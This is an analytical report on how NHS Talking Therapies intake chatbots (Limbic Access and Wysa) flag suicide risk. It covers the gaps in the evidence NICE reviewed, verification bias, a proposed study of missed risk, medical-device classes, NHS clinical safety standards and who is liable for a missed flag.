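|---|---|---|---|
| Everyturn study (Rollwage and colleagues) | 64,862 patients | Assessment length, waits, dropout, treatment level, recovery | Dropout rate |
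| 28-service study (Habicht and colleagues) | About 129,400 referrals | Number of referrals, users' comments | Comments asking for urgent support |
| Mind Matters validation, Surrey | Survey numbers not reported | Staff time, access, users' experience | Responsiveness to early risk, listed as a measure |
| Limbic usability test, first round | 16 patients, 15 clinicians | Reactions to a demonstration version | None |
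| Limbic usability test, final round | 16 patients, 40 clinicians | Ease of use, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy | None |
| Limbic clinician survey | 74 PWPs | Strain, wellbeing, performance in assessments | None |
| Limbic patient feedback | 17,931 users | Whether the referral process was helpful | Users who needed a human immediately |
| Limbic diagnostic model | 21,725 people | Whether the diagnosis was in the model's top two | None |
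| Limbic's answers to NICE | Various | Completion, waits, dropout, recovery, feedback | Dropout rate |
| Limbic's answers to the EAG | Various, including 5,030 people in a trial | Attendance, time, diagnosis | Missed assessments |
| Wysa's answers to NICE | 117,769 referrals | Completion, satisfaction, time saved | Unfinished referrals |
| Wysa's additional evidence | 160,691 patient records | Appointment length, completion, staff opinion | Unfinished referrals |
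| Wysa's answers to the EAG | 186,179 referrals | Staff time, satisfaction | Users who said it hadn't helped |

The outcomes the EAG lists for these studies don't include false negatives (people in danger whom the chatbot didn't flag), late responses to alerts, self-harm or deaths. So "no reported harms" mostly reflects what the researchers chose to count. Even a report on 186,179 Wysa referrals can't show how much risk the chatbot missed if nobody checked what happened to the people it didn't flag.

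The three Wysa figures also seem to be running totals from October to December 2024, so they overlap and can't be added together.

Of the 13 evaluations, only the Mind Matters validation lists any measures related to responding to risk. A team at the local NHS trust, Surrey and Borders Partnership, wrote it.

### What Surrey set out to measure

The team in Surrey compared self-referrals in the year before July 2021 with those in the following year, and surveyed or interviewed staff. Its measures included "responsiveness for early stages of risk", which could mean how quickly staff contacted someone whose answers worried them. The EAG's summary of the results covers access, staff time and satisfaction, but gives no figure for responsiveness.

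Before it introduced the chatbot, the service had recorded only the number of self-referrals, so the team called its work a validation rather than an evaluation. Even if the team had found that staff reached worrying cases within a day, nobody could have said whether this was faster or slower than before.

The share of Surrey referrals that arrived between 5pm and 9am also rose, from 38% to 42%. That is good for access, but it means that slightly more people were disclosing suicidal thoughts when the office was probably closed.

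Second, 75.5% of people who referred themselves completed the form "up until the MDS Assessment", the standard questionnaires that include item 9 of the PHQ-9. The wording is ambiguous, but about a quarter of people may have stopped before the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts. At Everyturn, 97% of chatbot users gave all the clinical information. The two figures may be compatible, because Everyturn's probably excludes people who gave up before submitting a referral.

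DigitalHealth.London, which introduces technology companies to NHS organisations in the capital, states on a poster about the same trust that Limbic's chatbot "prioritises risk patients". The results on the poster are a 30% increase in referrals, 3,000 clinical hours that the trust was expected to save in the first year, and positive feedback from 98.07% of the patients who gave any. The poster doesn't report how many patients the chatbot prioritised, how soon staff called them, or how many others it should have prioritised.

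### Users who needed a human

Limbic's feedback report contains the nearest thing to a count of people the chatbot failed. Of 17,931 users who rated the referral process, 94.3% found it helpful and 4.9% wanted more information or support. The remaining 0.8%, or about 143 people, rated it unhelpful and wrote that they needed immediate human attention.

If everyone who used a chatbot answered in the same way, 0.8% of 150,000 to 230,000 intakes would be about 1,200 to 1,800 people a year. That is enough to matter to a service planning its phone cover, but it isn't an estimate of missed risk.

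People can need a human immediately without being in danger. Some of the 143 may have been in crisis, while others may have been lonely, confused by the questions or tired of typing. The chatbot may also have flagged all those among them who were at risk. But the figure leaves out anyone who gave up before the end, and anyone who hid a plan from the chatbot and was happy with the process.

Limbic or the services could learn much more from these people by checking what risk level the chatbot gave them, whether it sent an alert, and when staff first spoke to them. The 0.8% would be fairly reassuring if almost all of those at risk had a flag and a call the same day, but alarming if half of them had a "low" tag.

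Wysa's feedback is less informative. At one service, when the chatbot asked users whether it had been able to help them that day, 2.3% answered "no" and 18.5% answered "somewhat". These answers don't show whether a user wanted an earlier appointment or was afraid they might harm themselves that night.

### Records outside the research

The first sign that a chatbot had missed someone at risk would probably appear outside the journals, perhaps in a trust's incident log or board papers, a manufacturer's report to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), or a letter from a coroner who believes action could prevent future deaths. None of these is on the EAG's list of sources. It searched medical and economic databases, trial registers, Google Scholar and company websites, and asked the companies for evidence. It was willing to include letters and opinion pieces that identified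 harms, but excluded studies that offered only anecdotes. Its finding is therefore weak evidence about incidents that staff or coroners recorded elsewhere.

Those records also have weaknesses. A coroner might not learn that the person had used a chatbot, because the patient record might show only an online self-referral. Staff who report an incident would mention the intake summary only if they suspected it had played a part. Incident reports also don't show how common a problem is, because three reports could come from three missed cases or from 300. But one well-investigated death could show exactly how a failure happened, which none of the large datasets in the table could do.

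The EAG mentions one MHRA decision, about Censeo, the rule-based questionnaire made by Psyomics. Censeo flags suicidality and self-harm, and emails the assessing team when a case looks urgent. In January 2025, after discussions with the company, the MHRA found that Psyomics had registered Censeo in the wrong risk class and that the company's clinical evaluation report lacked adequate evidence of safety and effectiveness.

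This wasn't a finding that Censeo had harmed anyone, and it doesn't apply to Limbic Access or the Wysa assistant. Talking Therapies services weren't using Censeo for referrals at the time. But four NHS organisations had contracts for the software, which flags suicide risk, before the company had satisfied the regulator that it was safe and effective.

### Why missed cases leave so little trace

Even a service that wanted to count its missed cases would find it difficult, because staff look hardest at the people the chatbot has already flagged. Take the earlier example of 10,000 referrals, in which 20 people are in serious danger and the chatbot flags 10 of them (these numbers are invented). Staff phone everyone with a flag and recognise all 10. The service then works out how well the chatbot did, using only the cases it knows about:

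| Unflagged people whose danger clinicians recognise | Cases the service knows about | Share of known cases that had a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 5 of 10 | 15 | 67% |
| 0 of 10 | 10 | 100% |

The chatbot performs equally badly in all three rows, but it appears perfect in the service where clinicians find none of the people it missed. Researchers call this verification bias. Because of it, a service can't judge its risk flags from its ordinary records unless clinicians check people without flags as carefully as people with them.

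Errors that clinicians catch can also go unrecorded. Suppose a clinician reads a "low" risk tag, asks about risk anyway and learns that the patient has been stockpiling tablets. The clinician agrees a safety plan with the patient and perhaps calls the crisis team, but has no reason to record that the tag was wrong. A service could count these corrections by adding a question to the assessment form that asks whether the clinician found a risk the intake summary had not shown.

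Other people drop out of the data before a clinician can discover a missed risk. At the service whose chatbot redirected a fifth of its referrals, any study that began at the assessment would exclude everyone who was redirected.

People who give up partway are even harder to follow. At services where the Wysa assistant was the only way to self-refer online, 117,416 of 128,741 referrals completed the demographic questions. That 91.2% completion rate is good for an online form, but the other 11,325 stopped before the chatbot had asked about suicidal thoughts. In three case studies where the service also offered an ordinary web form, only 69.1% to 72.5% completed the chatbot's questions. Many of the others may have switched to the form or phoned instead. Some probably decided not to ask for help, and the service can't find out without a name or phone number for them.

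The consequences of missed risk usually show up outside the Talking Therapies service. A person who takes an overdose while waiting for an assessment goes to an emergency department, which another trust may run. The Talking Therapies service may learn only that they missed their appointment, and would then count them as a dropout. Everyturn's chatbot users dropped out less often than its other patients, but a dropout rate doesn't separate people who left because they felt better from people who died.

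### What a result of zero would mean

Limbic gave the EAG early results from 5,030 people in its trial of two versions of the chatbot. The results cover diagnoses, time and dropout, and the EAG's account of them includes no count of suicides, suicide attempts or missed flags. Even if the researchers had looked for serious events and found none, that alone would not show that the chatbot was safe.

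A simple calculation shows how little that would prove. If each person has a probability *p* of a serious event, the chance that *n* people all avoid one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a result of zero is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large groups, it works out at about 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ 5,030 ≈ 1 in 1,700

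A rate of 1 in 1,700 would mean about 90 to 140 serious events a year across 150,000 to 230,000 annual chatbot intakes. The true number could be far lower, but a trial of this size couldn't rule that many out. Wysa has registered a trial with only 100 participants, and even if it found no serious events, that would be compatible with a rate of 3 in 100.

Deaths are especially uninformative over such a short period. If people referred to Talking Therapies died by suicide at the same rate as English mental health patients in general (35.5 per 100,000 a year), about 0.1 deaths would be expected among 5,030 people during an average wait of 21.5 days. Nine out of ten trials of this size would record no deaths during the wait, whether or not the risk flags worked. Even if the chatbot doubled the suicide rate, eight out of ten would still record none. Because Limbic's trial excludes people in crisis,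 the expected number is probably lower still.

The trial's size also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a flag can only miss people who are in danger, and there may be very few of them. If 10 of the 5,030 people were in serious danger and the chatbot flagged all 10, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, which would mean it misses about a quarter of those at serious risk.

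### Cheaper tests and their limits

One inexpensive approach would be to compare how the software and a group of clinicians rate suicide risk in the same written cases. This would show whether the software rates particular wording sensibly, and whether a small change of phrase turns a "high" tag into a "low" one.

But agreement with clinicians is a poor measure of missed risk, since clinicians had seen little or no immediate risk in most of the patients whose suicides the National Confidential Inquiry counted. Software that matched them perfectly would make the same mistakes. Written cases also contain only what the imaginary patient has disclosed. Results for one system wouldn't apply to another, either. A general-purpose language model rates a paragraph of text, while Limbic Access's risk tag appears to depend partly on a questionnaire score.

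Limbic has already used a better design to study diagnosis. In the final round of its usability testing, 40 clinicians looked at 40 example referrals. The software had selected the right extra anxiety questionnaire in 20 referrals and the wrong one in the other 20. Clinicians' choice of main problem was 4.4 percentage points more accurate on average when they had the extra questionnaire.

The same method would work for risk. Researchers could give clinicians realistic referrals, some with a misleading "low" risk tag, and see how many clinicians still asked to speak to the person urgently. This would show how clinicians respond to a wrong tag, but not how often the live product produces one. Ideally, the clinicians would also interview actors playing the patients, because many might notice risks in conversation that they had missed in the written referral.

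### A study that would count missed risk

To find out how often a live chatbot misses someone at risk, researchers would have to examine the people it didn't flag. They would start with everyone who gave enough details to be contacted, including people the chatbot later redirected and people who didn't finish the questions. They would also record the software version and the service's settings, because results from one set of thresholds might not apply to another.

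Within a day or two, clinicians would phone everyone with a flag and a random sample of those without one. They wouldn't see the flag or the intake summary. They would ask each person about suicidal thoughts, plans and circumstances, then record whether that person needed help that day instead of assigning another risk category. A second clinician could listen to some of the recordings to check how often the two agree.

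The main obstacle is the number of calls needed. If 1 in 900 unflagged people were in serious danger, as in the earlier invented example, researchers who phoned 1,000 of them would have a one in three chance of finding nobody in danger. They would need about 9,000 calls to find 10 people. At 20 minutes each, those calls would take 3,000 hours of clinical time, as much as the chatbot was expected to save in a year, according to the poster on Surrey.

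Researchers could reduce the work by concentrating on people who showed some sign of risk but were not flagged. Limbic told NICE that its output includes the item 9 score, any risk words it detected, and the person's answer about keeping safe. Maya's short summary contained less, so what a clinician sees may depend on which screen they open. Suppose that 1,500 of the 9,000 unflagged people had scored above 0 on item 9, used a worrying phrase or skipped the questions, and that 8 of the 10 people in danger were among them. Phoning all 1,500, plus one in ten of the other 7,500, would take 2,250 calls and about 750 hours.

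This would still tell researchers very little about the other two people, who gave the chatbot no sign of danger. The phone calls would also change what happened next, since a clinician who finds someone in danger has to help them. To see what happens without the extra call, researchers would need to use hospital and death records to follow the people they hadn't phoned. They could count emergency visits for self-harm, admissions and suicides after a week, a month and six months. Deaths would take longest to confirm, because an inquest can delay the registration of a suspected suicide.

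Limbic's registered study of up to 300,000 people might offer a quicker start, because its researchers planned to link chatbot answers to later treatment records. They would need to add hospital and death records and get permission to include people who had not consented, since those who leave early or die are the least likely to have consented.

The same study should record when the chatbot sent each alert, when a member of staff opened it, and when someone reached the person. The researchers should report the longest delays as well as the average, which would hide them, and should report nights and weekends separately from office hours.

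None of this work is clearly on NICE's list. NICE's committee named gaps in the evidence on the quality of information, acceptability, staff time, users' experience and costs. The EAG proposed six research questions, one of which would compare the problem descriptors from clinical assessments with a "gold standard" and calculate sensitivity and specificity. It didn't propose doing the same for risk flags, though researchers could. The chatbots' approval depends on the evidence in NICE's plan (NICE, *Resource impact summary report*, 2025), so companies have less reason to collect other evidence, including on the accuracy of risk flags.

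The EAG suggested a suitable way to compare providers, by randomly choosing which ones introduce a chatbot or, if that isn't feasible, by comparing providers before and after they introduce one with similar providers that don't. To measure missed risk, researchers would need to count self-harm and suicide across each provider's whole local population, not only among people who referred themselves. Otherwise, a chatbot that persuaded more people in danger to ask for help could appear more harmful than a phone line that few of them called.

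## What regulators and the NHS require of the clinician's check

None of the evaluations that the EAG reviewed for NICE measured how often clinicians catch a risk that an intake chatbot misses, so patients' safety depends partly on whether anyone is required to check. The Talking Therapies manual requires a clinician-led assessment, but a clinician can comply without re-examining the chatbot's output. Medical device law, NHS safety standards and NICE's conditions add duties, mostly for companies and services. These rules mostly depend on the clinician's check working, but few require anyone to prove that it does.

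### Why Limbic Access and Wysa's tool are in different classes

In Great Britain, software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does more than store information, pass it on or do a sum that users can easily check. The regulator's guidance, the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, gives two examples. A form that adds up PHQ-9 answers can fall outside device law if its maker has shown that typical users can spot a wrong total. An algorithm that lists high-risk users for a coach counts as a medical device because the coach has too many users to check every result.

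Device law sorts products by risk. Class I is the lowest, and MHRA's *Medical devices regulations* gives some syringes as an example. MHRA explains that makers certify Class I products themselves, but an independent organisation called an approved body has to assess anything in Class IIa or above.

For intake chatbots, the line between the two classes mostly depends on diagnosis. Software belongs in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", which covers three situations:

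- The software makes the diagnosis by itself.
- It provides decisive information for a diagnosis.
- Its maker claims that it can do a clinician's diagnostic work or support it.

Limbic Access estimates how likely a person is to have each of several conditions, so Class IIa fits. Limbic announced its Class IIa certification in January 2023, according to Bdaily's *Health tech startup achieves world-first certification for AI mental health chatbot* (2023). The MHRA also describes a hypothetical Class IIa product that closely resembles Limbic Access. It reports the probability of mental health conditions, and clinicians rely on it as decisive information when they triage patients and choose treatments. It also shortens assessments and reduces changes of treatment, two benefits that Limbic claims for its own chatbot.

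NICE doesn't describe Wysa's tool as predicting diagnoses. Limbic still argued, in NICE's *Draft Guidance Themed Comments*, that Class I was wrong for software that triages people and writes reports to support clinical decisions. NICE asked the MHRA, which confirmed that Wysa's tool was correctly in Class I. NICE doesn't give the MHRA's reasons, but the main one is probably that the tool doesn't predict diagnoses.

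A product's class is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a missed suicide risk would be. European Union rules, which apply in Northern Ireland, take more account of the consequences. Under those rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and Class III if they could cause death. The MHRA expects almost all mental health software that counts as a device to be at least Class IIa under these rules. A tool like Wysa's would probably need an outside assessment in Northern Ireland that it doesn't need in England.

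How services use a product can also matter to its classification. The provider that used Wysa's answers to halve most patients' assessments came close to letting the software decide how much care they got. That was the provider's decision, so it doesn't show that Wysa's tool is in the wrong class. But the MHRA recognises the general problem, and its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop on how real-world use can change a device's scope and classification.

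### What an external audit covers

Limbic told NICE that an approved body audits Class II products at least once a year and that the maker must substantiate its clinical claims. Limbic had an interest in stressing this because it objected to NICE treating the evidence for the two chatbots as broadly comparable. The difference in oversight is real, though. Auditors typically examine how a company designs and tests its software, controls changes to it, and handles complaints and safety problems after it goes on sale.

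The auditors examine the company, not the clinicians who use its product. An auditor could check the evidence behind Limbic's 93% figure without learning whether PWPs ever open a patient's free text. They may also have seen figures on missed risk, since a manufacturer has to manage the dangers of its device, but companies don't normally publish audit reports.

The most direct requirement concerning the clinician's check applies to makers of software that reports the probability of mental health conditions. They can put it in Class I only with evidence that clinicians don't treat its output as decisive. The MHRA also expects them to keep monitoring this after launch. It suggests that the software could prompt clinicians to record what other information they used, and flag cases where they went against its output. A service with those records could see how often clinicians disagreed with the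 output and why.

This demand doesn't apply in Class IIa. A maker that accepts that clinicians will rely on its product has to show that the product is good enough for that, but not that clinicians question it. That is reasonable for a blood test, which a doctor can't redo by talking to the patient. It fits less well with Limbic Access, because NICE's view that the product is low risk depends on clinicians making their own judgement.

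NICE could reply that it evaluated only the information-gathering part of the product and left out the suggested diagnoses. But when NICE changed the evaluation's title from "pre-assess people" to "gather information", Limbic objected that the new title implied a passive, administrative role, and that gathering information "still influences clinical decision making". Limbic was defending the value of its product, but critics who worry about clinicians deferring to the software make much the same point.

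### How Censeo ended up in the wrong class

Self-certification depends on the maker choosing the right class. Psyomics had registered Censeo as Class I. In January 2025, the MHRA found that this class was wrong and that there was too little evidence that the software was safe and effective. MHRA's *Field Safety Notices* (2025) lists a notice about version 3, dated 22 January. Companies use these notices to tell customers about a safety problem or a corrective action.

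The NHS organisations that already had contracts for Censeo might have assumed that the regulator had assessed the evidence, when the company had only certified itself.

In July 2025, NICE removed Censeo from the description of the technologies in its guidance, the only change it lists since publication. Psyomics now sells a platform called beseen, which it also offers to talking therapies services. Psyomics' *Beseen for Mental Health* describes the platform's purpose as collecting, storing and communicating information to support triage and assessment. Storing information and passing it on unchanged are among the functions the MHRA considers too simple to make software a medical device. The description may be accurate, but a buyer would still need to ask whether the platform ranks or flags patients, because that could make it a device.

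### The two clinical safety standards

The NHS has two safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes it, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys it. Both require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained to manage safety risks. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the organisation will prevent it, and a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

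An entry about Maya, the invented patient with a "low" tag, might look like this:

| Part of the hazard log | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot tags someone with a suicide plan as low risk |
| Possible cause | The person says they can keep themselves safe, and the software misses a warning in the free text |
| Possible harm | Nobody calls before the appointment, and the person attempts suicide |
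| Maker's control | The summary shows the answer to item 9 and the person's own words beside the tag |
| Service's control | A PWP asks every patient about suicidal thoughts, whatever the tag |
| Evidence that the controls work | The service reviews 20 recorded assessments a month |

The maker can't complete this entry alone, because two services with identical software can face quite different risks. Limbic or Wysa can decide what appears on the screen, but only the service knows whether anyone reads alerts on a Saturday night or whether its PWPs have 30 minutes for an assessment.

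These standards come closest to requiring a real check. A service that names the clinician as its protection against a wrong tag has to explain why that protection is adequate. It could still do this badly, by writing "clinician reviews all referrals" in the log without finding out what the review involves. The standards set out how to manage risk but leave the service to decide how often to test its clinicians' checks and what share of missed risks they should catch.

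One expert doubted that services understand these duties. NICE's documents give some reason to share that doubt, because they make the service's half of the work easy to overlook. NICE's list of costs to consider included DCB0129 but not DCB0160. The clinical expert who told the committee that the companies are responsible for managing clinical risk also described only the maker's half. Other experts warned NICE that the costs of digital safety assurance can be significant, so a small service might be tempted to file the company's safety case and do little work of its own.

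### NICE's conditions and evidence plan

NICE published its guidance, now numbered HTG756, on 24 July 2025 as HTE30. Under the guidance, services can use Limbic Access and Wysa's tool for three years with core NHS funding while the companies collect evidence. Each product also needs the appropriate regulatory approval, including approval under the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), an NHS checklist that covers clinical safety, data protection, security and usability.

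The companies have to arrange the studies and the funding for them. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital front door technologies* (2025) gave them six months, until January 2026, to confirm that agreements were in place. After that, they must confirm every year that the work is on track. NICE can withdraw the guidance if they don't meet these conditions.

The plan doesn't ask for data on missed risk. The information it wants includes the following:

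- How many people complete the chatbot's questions and attend their assessment.
- How long clinicians spend on the assessment and on reading the chatbot's information.
- Whether patients change treatment and how many complete it.
- PHQ-9 scores, other symptom scores and problem descriptors.
- What patients think of the chatbot and what clinicians think of its quality.

The plan doesn't mention false reassurance, late responses to alerts, self-harm or suicide. It also doesn't cover how often clinicians change or reject the chatbot's output. The time they spend reading it would give a rough idea of how closely they check it, since 20 seconds is too short to examine a summary closely, but a clinician could read for ten minutes and still accept a wrong tag.

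The plan comes much closer to testing the clinician's check for diagnosis. If a service uses the software's suggested problem descriptors, NICE wants a study that compares clinicians working alone with clinicians who see the suggestions. Researchers would judge both sets of diagnoses against a structured diagnostic interview, such as the Mini-International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI). The study could show whether the suggestions lead clinicians towards wrong diagnoses.

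NICE added this after NHS England objected to the draft plan and one of its officials warned that there would otherwise be "discussion about whether the NHS will recognise the Guidance". Nobody seems to have pushed as hard for a study of risk flags. Such a study might not take much more work, because the standard MINI already asks about suicidality. But researchers would need to use the answers themselves rather than the interview's low, moderate and high categories, which NHS England now tells staff to avoid.

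In the draft guidance, NICE wrote that checking for risks such as self-harm and suicide "is always prioritised" at referral. NICE deleted the sentence after NHS England commented, in the same consultation, that the passage confused screening with assessment. In the final version, NICE describes a professional contacting the person if there are concerns about risk, but sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to look for concerns the software missed. The deletion probably made the guidance more accurate, because the draft had presented a safeguard as universal when some services don't have it.

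Companies must tell NICE as soon as possible about "new safety concerns" that could affect the collection of evidence. That might reveal a serious failure. But a company can report only what it knows, and even services may not hear about missed cases.

NICE will review the evidence after the three-year period ends in July 2028. According to the plan, the committee may be able to recommend products that have evidence on clinical impact, acceptability and completion, and cost or time savings. A company could meet those minimum standards without reporting how often its risk flags are wrong.

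NICE doesn't appear to have changed any of this in 2026. A May 2026 archive copy of the guidance's resources page still listed only documents from July 2025. The companies may have sent their confirmations privately, since the plan doesn't say NICE will publish them.

### Who answers for a missed flag

No rule written for intake chatbots determines who is responsible when one misses someone in danger. NICE states that its guidance does not override professionals' individual responsibility to make appropriate decisions for each patient. It also tells providers to have arrangements for reviewing, authorising and monitoring new devices. Otherwise, the ordinary law of negligence applies, and a patient or bereaved family would have to show that someone owed a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused harm as a result.

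The consequences would depend largely on where the process failed. If Maya spoke to a PWP who saw the chatbot's "low" tag and never asked about suicidal thoughts, the PWP could face questions from their employer and professional body. A claim for compensation would usually be against the employer, which is generally liable for its staff's negligence at work. Even if the tag explained the mistake, it probably wouldn't excuse it, because practitioners have to assess the person themselves.

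The service would bear more responsibility than any individual clinician if nobody opened a 2am Saturday alert until Monday, or if the service had cut assessments to 30 minutes without considering the risk. Services also choose some of the software's settings, so a service that set a poor threshold couldn't easily blame the maker. Wysa's flags follow criteria set by the service, and Limbic told NICE that its chatbot stops people from continuing only if they fail the service's age or GP-location requirements.

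The maker's responsibility is clearest when the software doesn't do what the company claims, for example if it misses a plain statement of intent. A family could argue that the company was negligent. They might also sue under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but the Act predates this kind of software and doesn't clearly cover software supplied on its own. The company would probably reply that it sold a tool to inform clinicians, who were supposed to check its output.

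Each party can therefore point to another as the safeguard. The maker relies on the clinician, the clinician relies on a summary the service chose, and the service relies on the maker's safety documents. More than one of them can be liable, so a family still has a remedy, but a court only looks at the arrangement after someone has come to harm.

Reporting errors could reveal a pattern earlier. NICE directs people to the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme for problems with medical devices, and the MHRA's *Report on adverse event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* lists incorrect AI assessments among the events to report. A PWP who finds that a "low" tag was badly wrong could report it even if the patient is now safe, but a busy PWP may not think of a mistake they caught as an incident.

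### A law that names the clinician's review

Illinois takes a more direct approach in its 2025 law on AI in therapy, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. A licensed professional must review and approve any therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans that AI produces, and remains fully responsible for the AI's output. The law also bars professionals from letting AI make therapeutic decisions independently or detect a client's emotions or mental state. The ban on detection could be a problem for a chatbot that infers depression from free text.

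Illinois therefore makes a particular person legally responsible for the review, while the rules in England mostly require an assessment and leave it to local practice how the chatbot's output is handled. The Illinois approach makes it harder for everyone involved to assume that someone else has checked. But the duty to review covers recommendations and treatment plans, so it may not apply to a risk flag that only helps staff decide whom to call first. The law also doesn't specify how thorough a review has to be, so a professional who clicks "approve" after a few seconds might comply.

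### What changed in 2026

The MHRA has been working on new rules for AI, but it hasn't yet changed the classes that apply to these chatbots. It updated its guidance on mental health software in July 2026, and the only change it lists is to the wording of an example about software that records consultations. According to that guidance, the MHRA is still developing the legal text on software classes for the new UK framework.

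Larger changes may follow. In September, the MHRA published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which makes recommendations for a future framework. The health technology news site HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission's research disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who respond to this kind of research often have strong views, so the figure may overstate dissatisfaction across the health service.

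Two projects deal specifically with mental health. In a June newsletter, the MHRA (2026) invited comments on a planned British Standards Institution standard for clinical evidence, covering both safety and effectiveness. On 23 November, the MHRA and NICE opened a testing programme for developers, announced in the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). The programme will examine patient safety and what evidence regulators should require, according to Business Quarter's *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme* (2026). Either project could lead to a requirement to measure missed risk, but neither obliges Limbic or Wysa to do so now.

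The MHRA has also discussed how to monitor clinicians' checks. Its *AI Airlock PMS Simulation Report*, from a workshop on monitoring AI devices after they go on sale, suggests that changes in how often users agree with a device might be a sign of automation bias. The report isn't formal policy, and the measure would need careful interpretation, because clinicians also agree with software when it is right. For example, clinicians at one service might accept 85% of a chatbot's suggested diagnoses in its first month and 97% a year later (these figures are invented). If neither the software nor the mix of patients had changed, the service would have good reason to check whether its clinicians had stopped questioning the suggestions.
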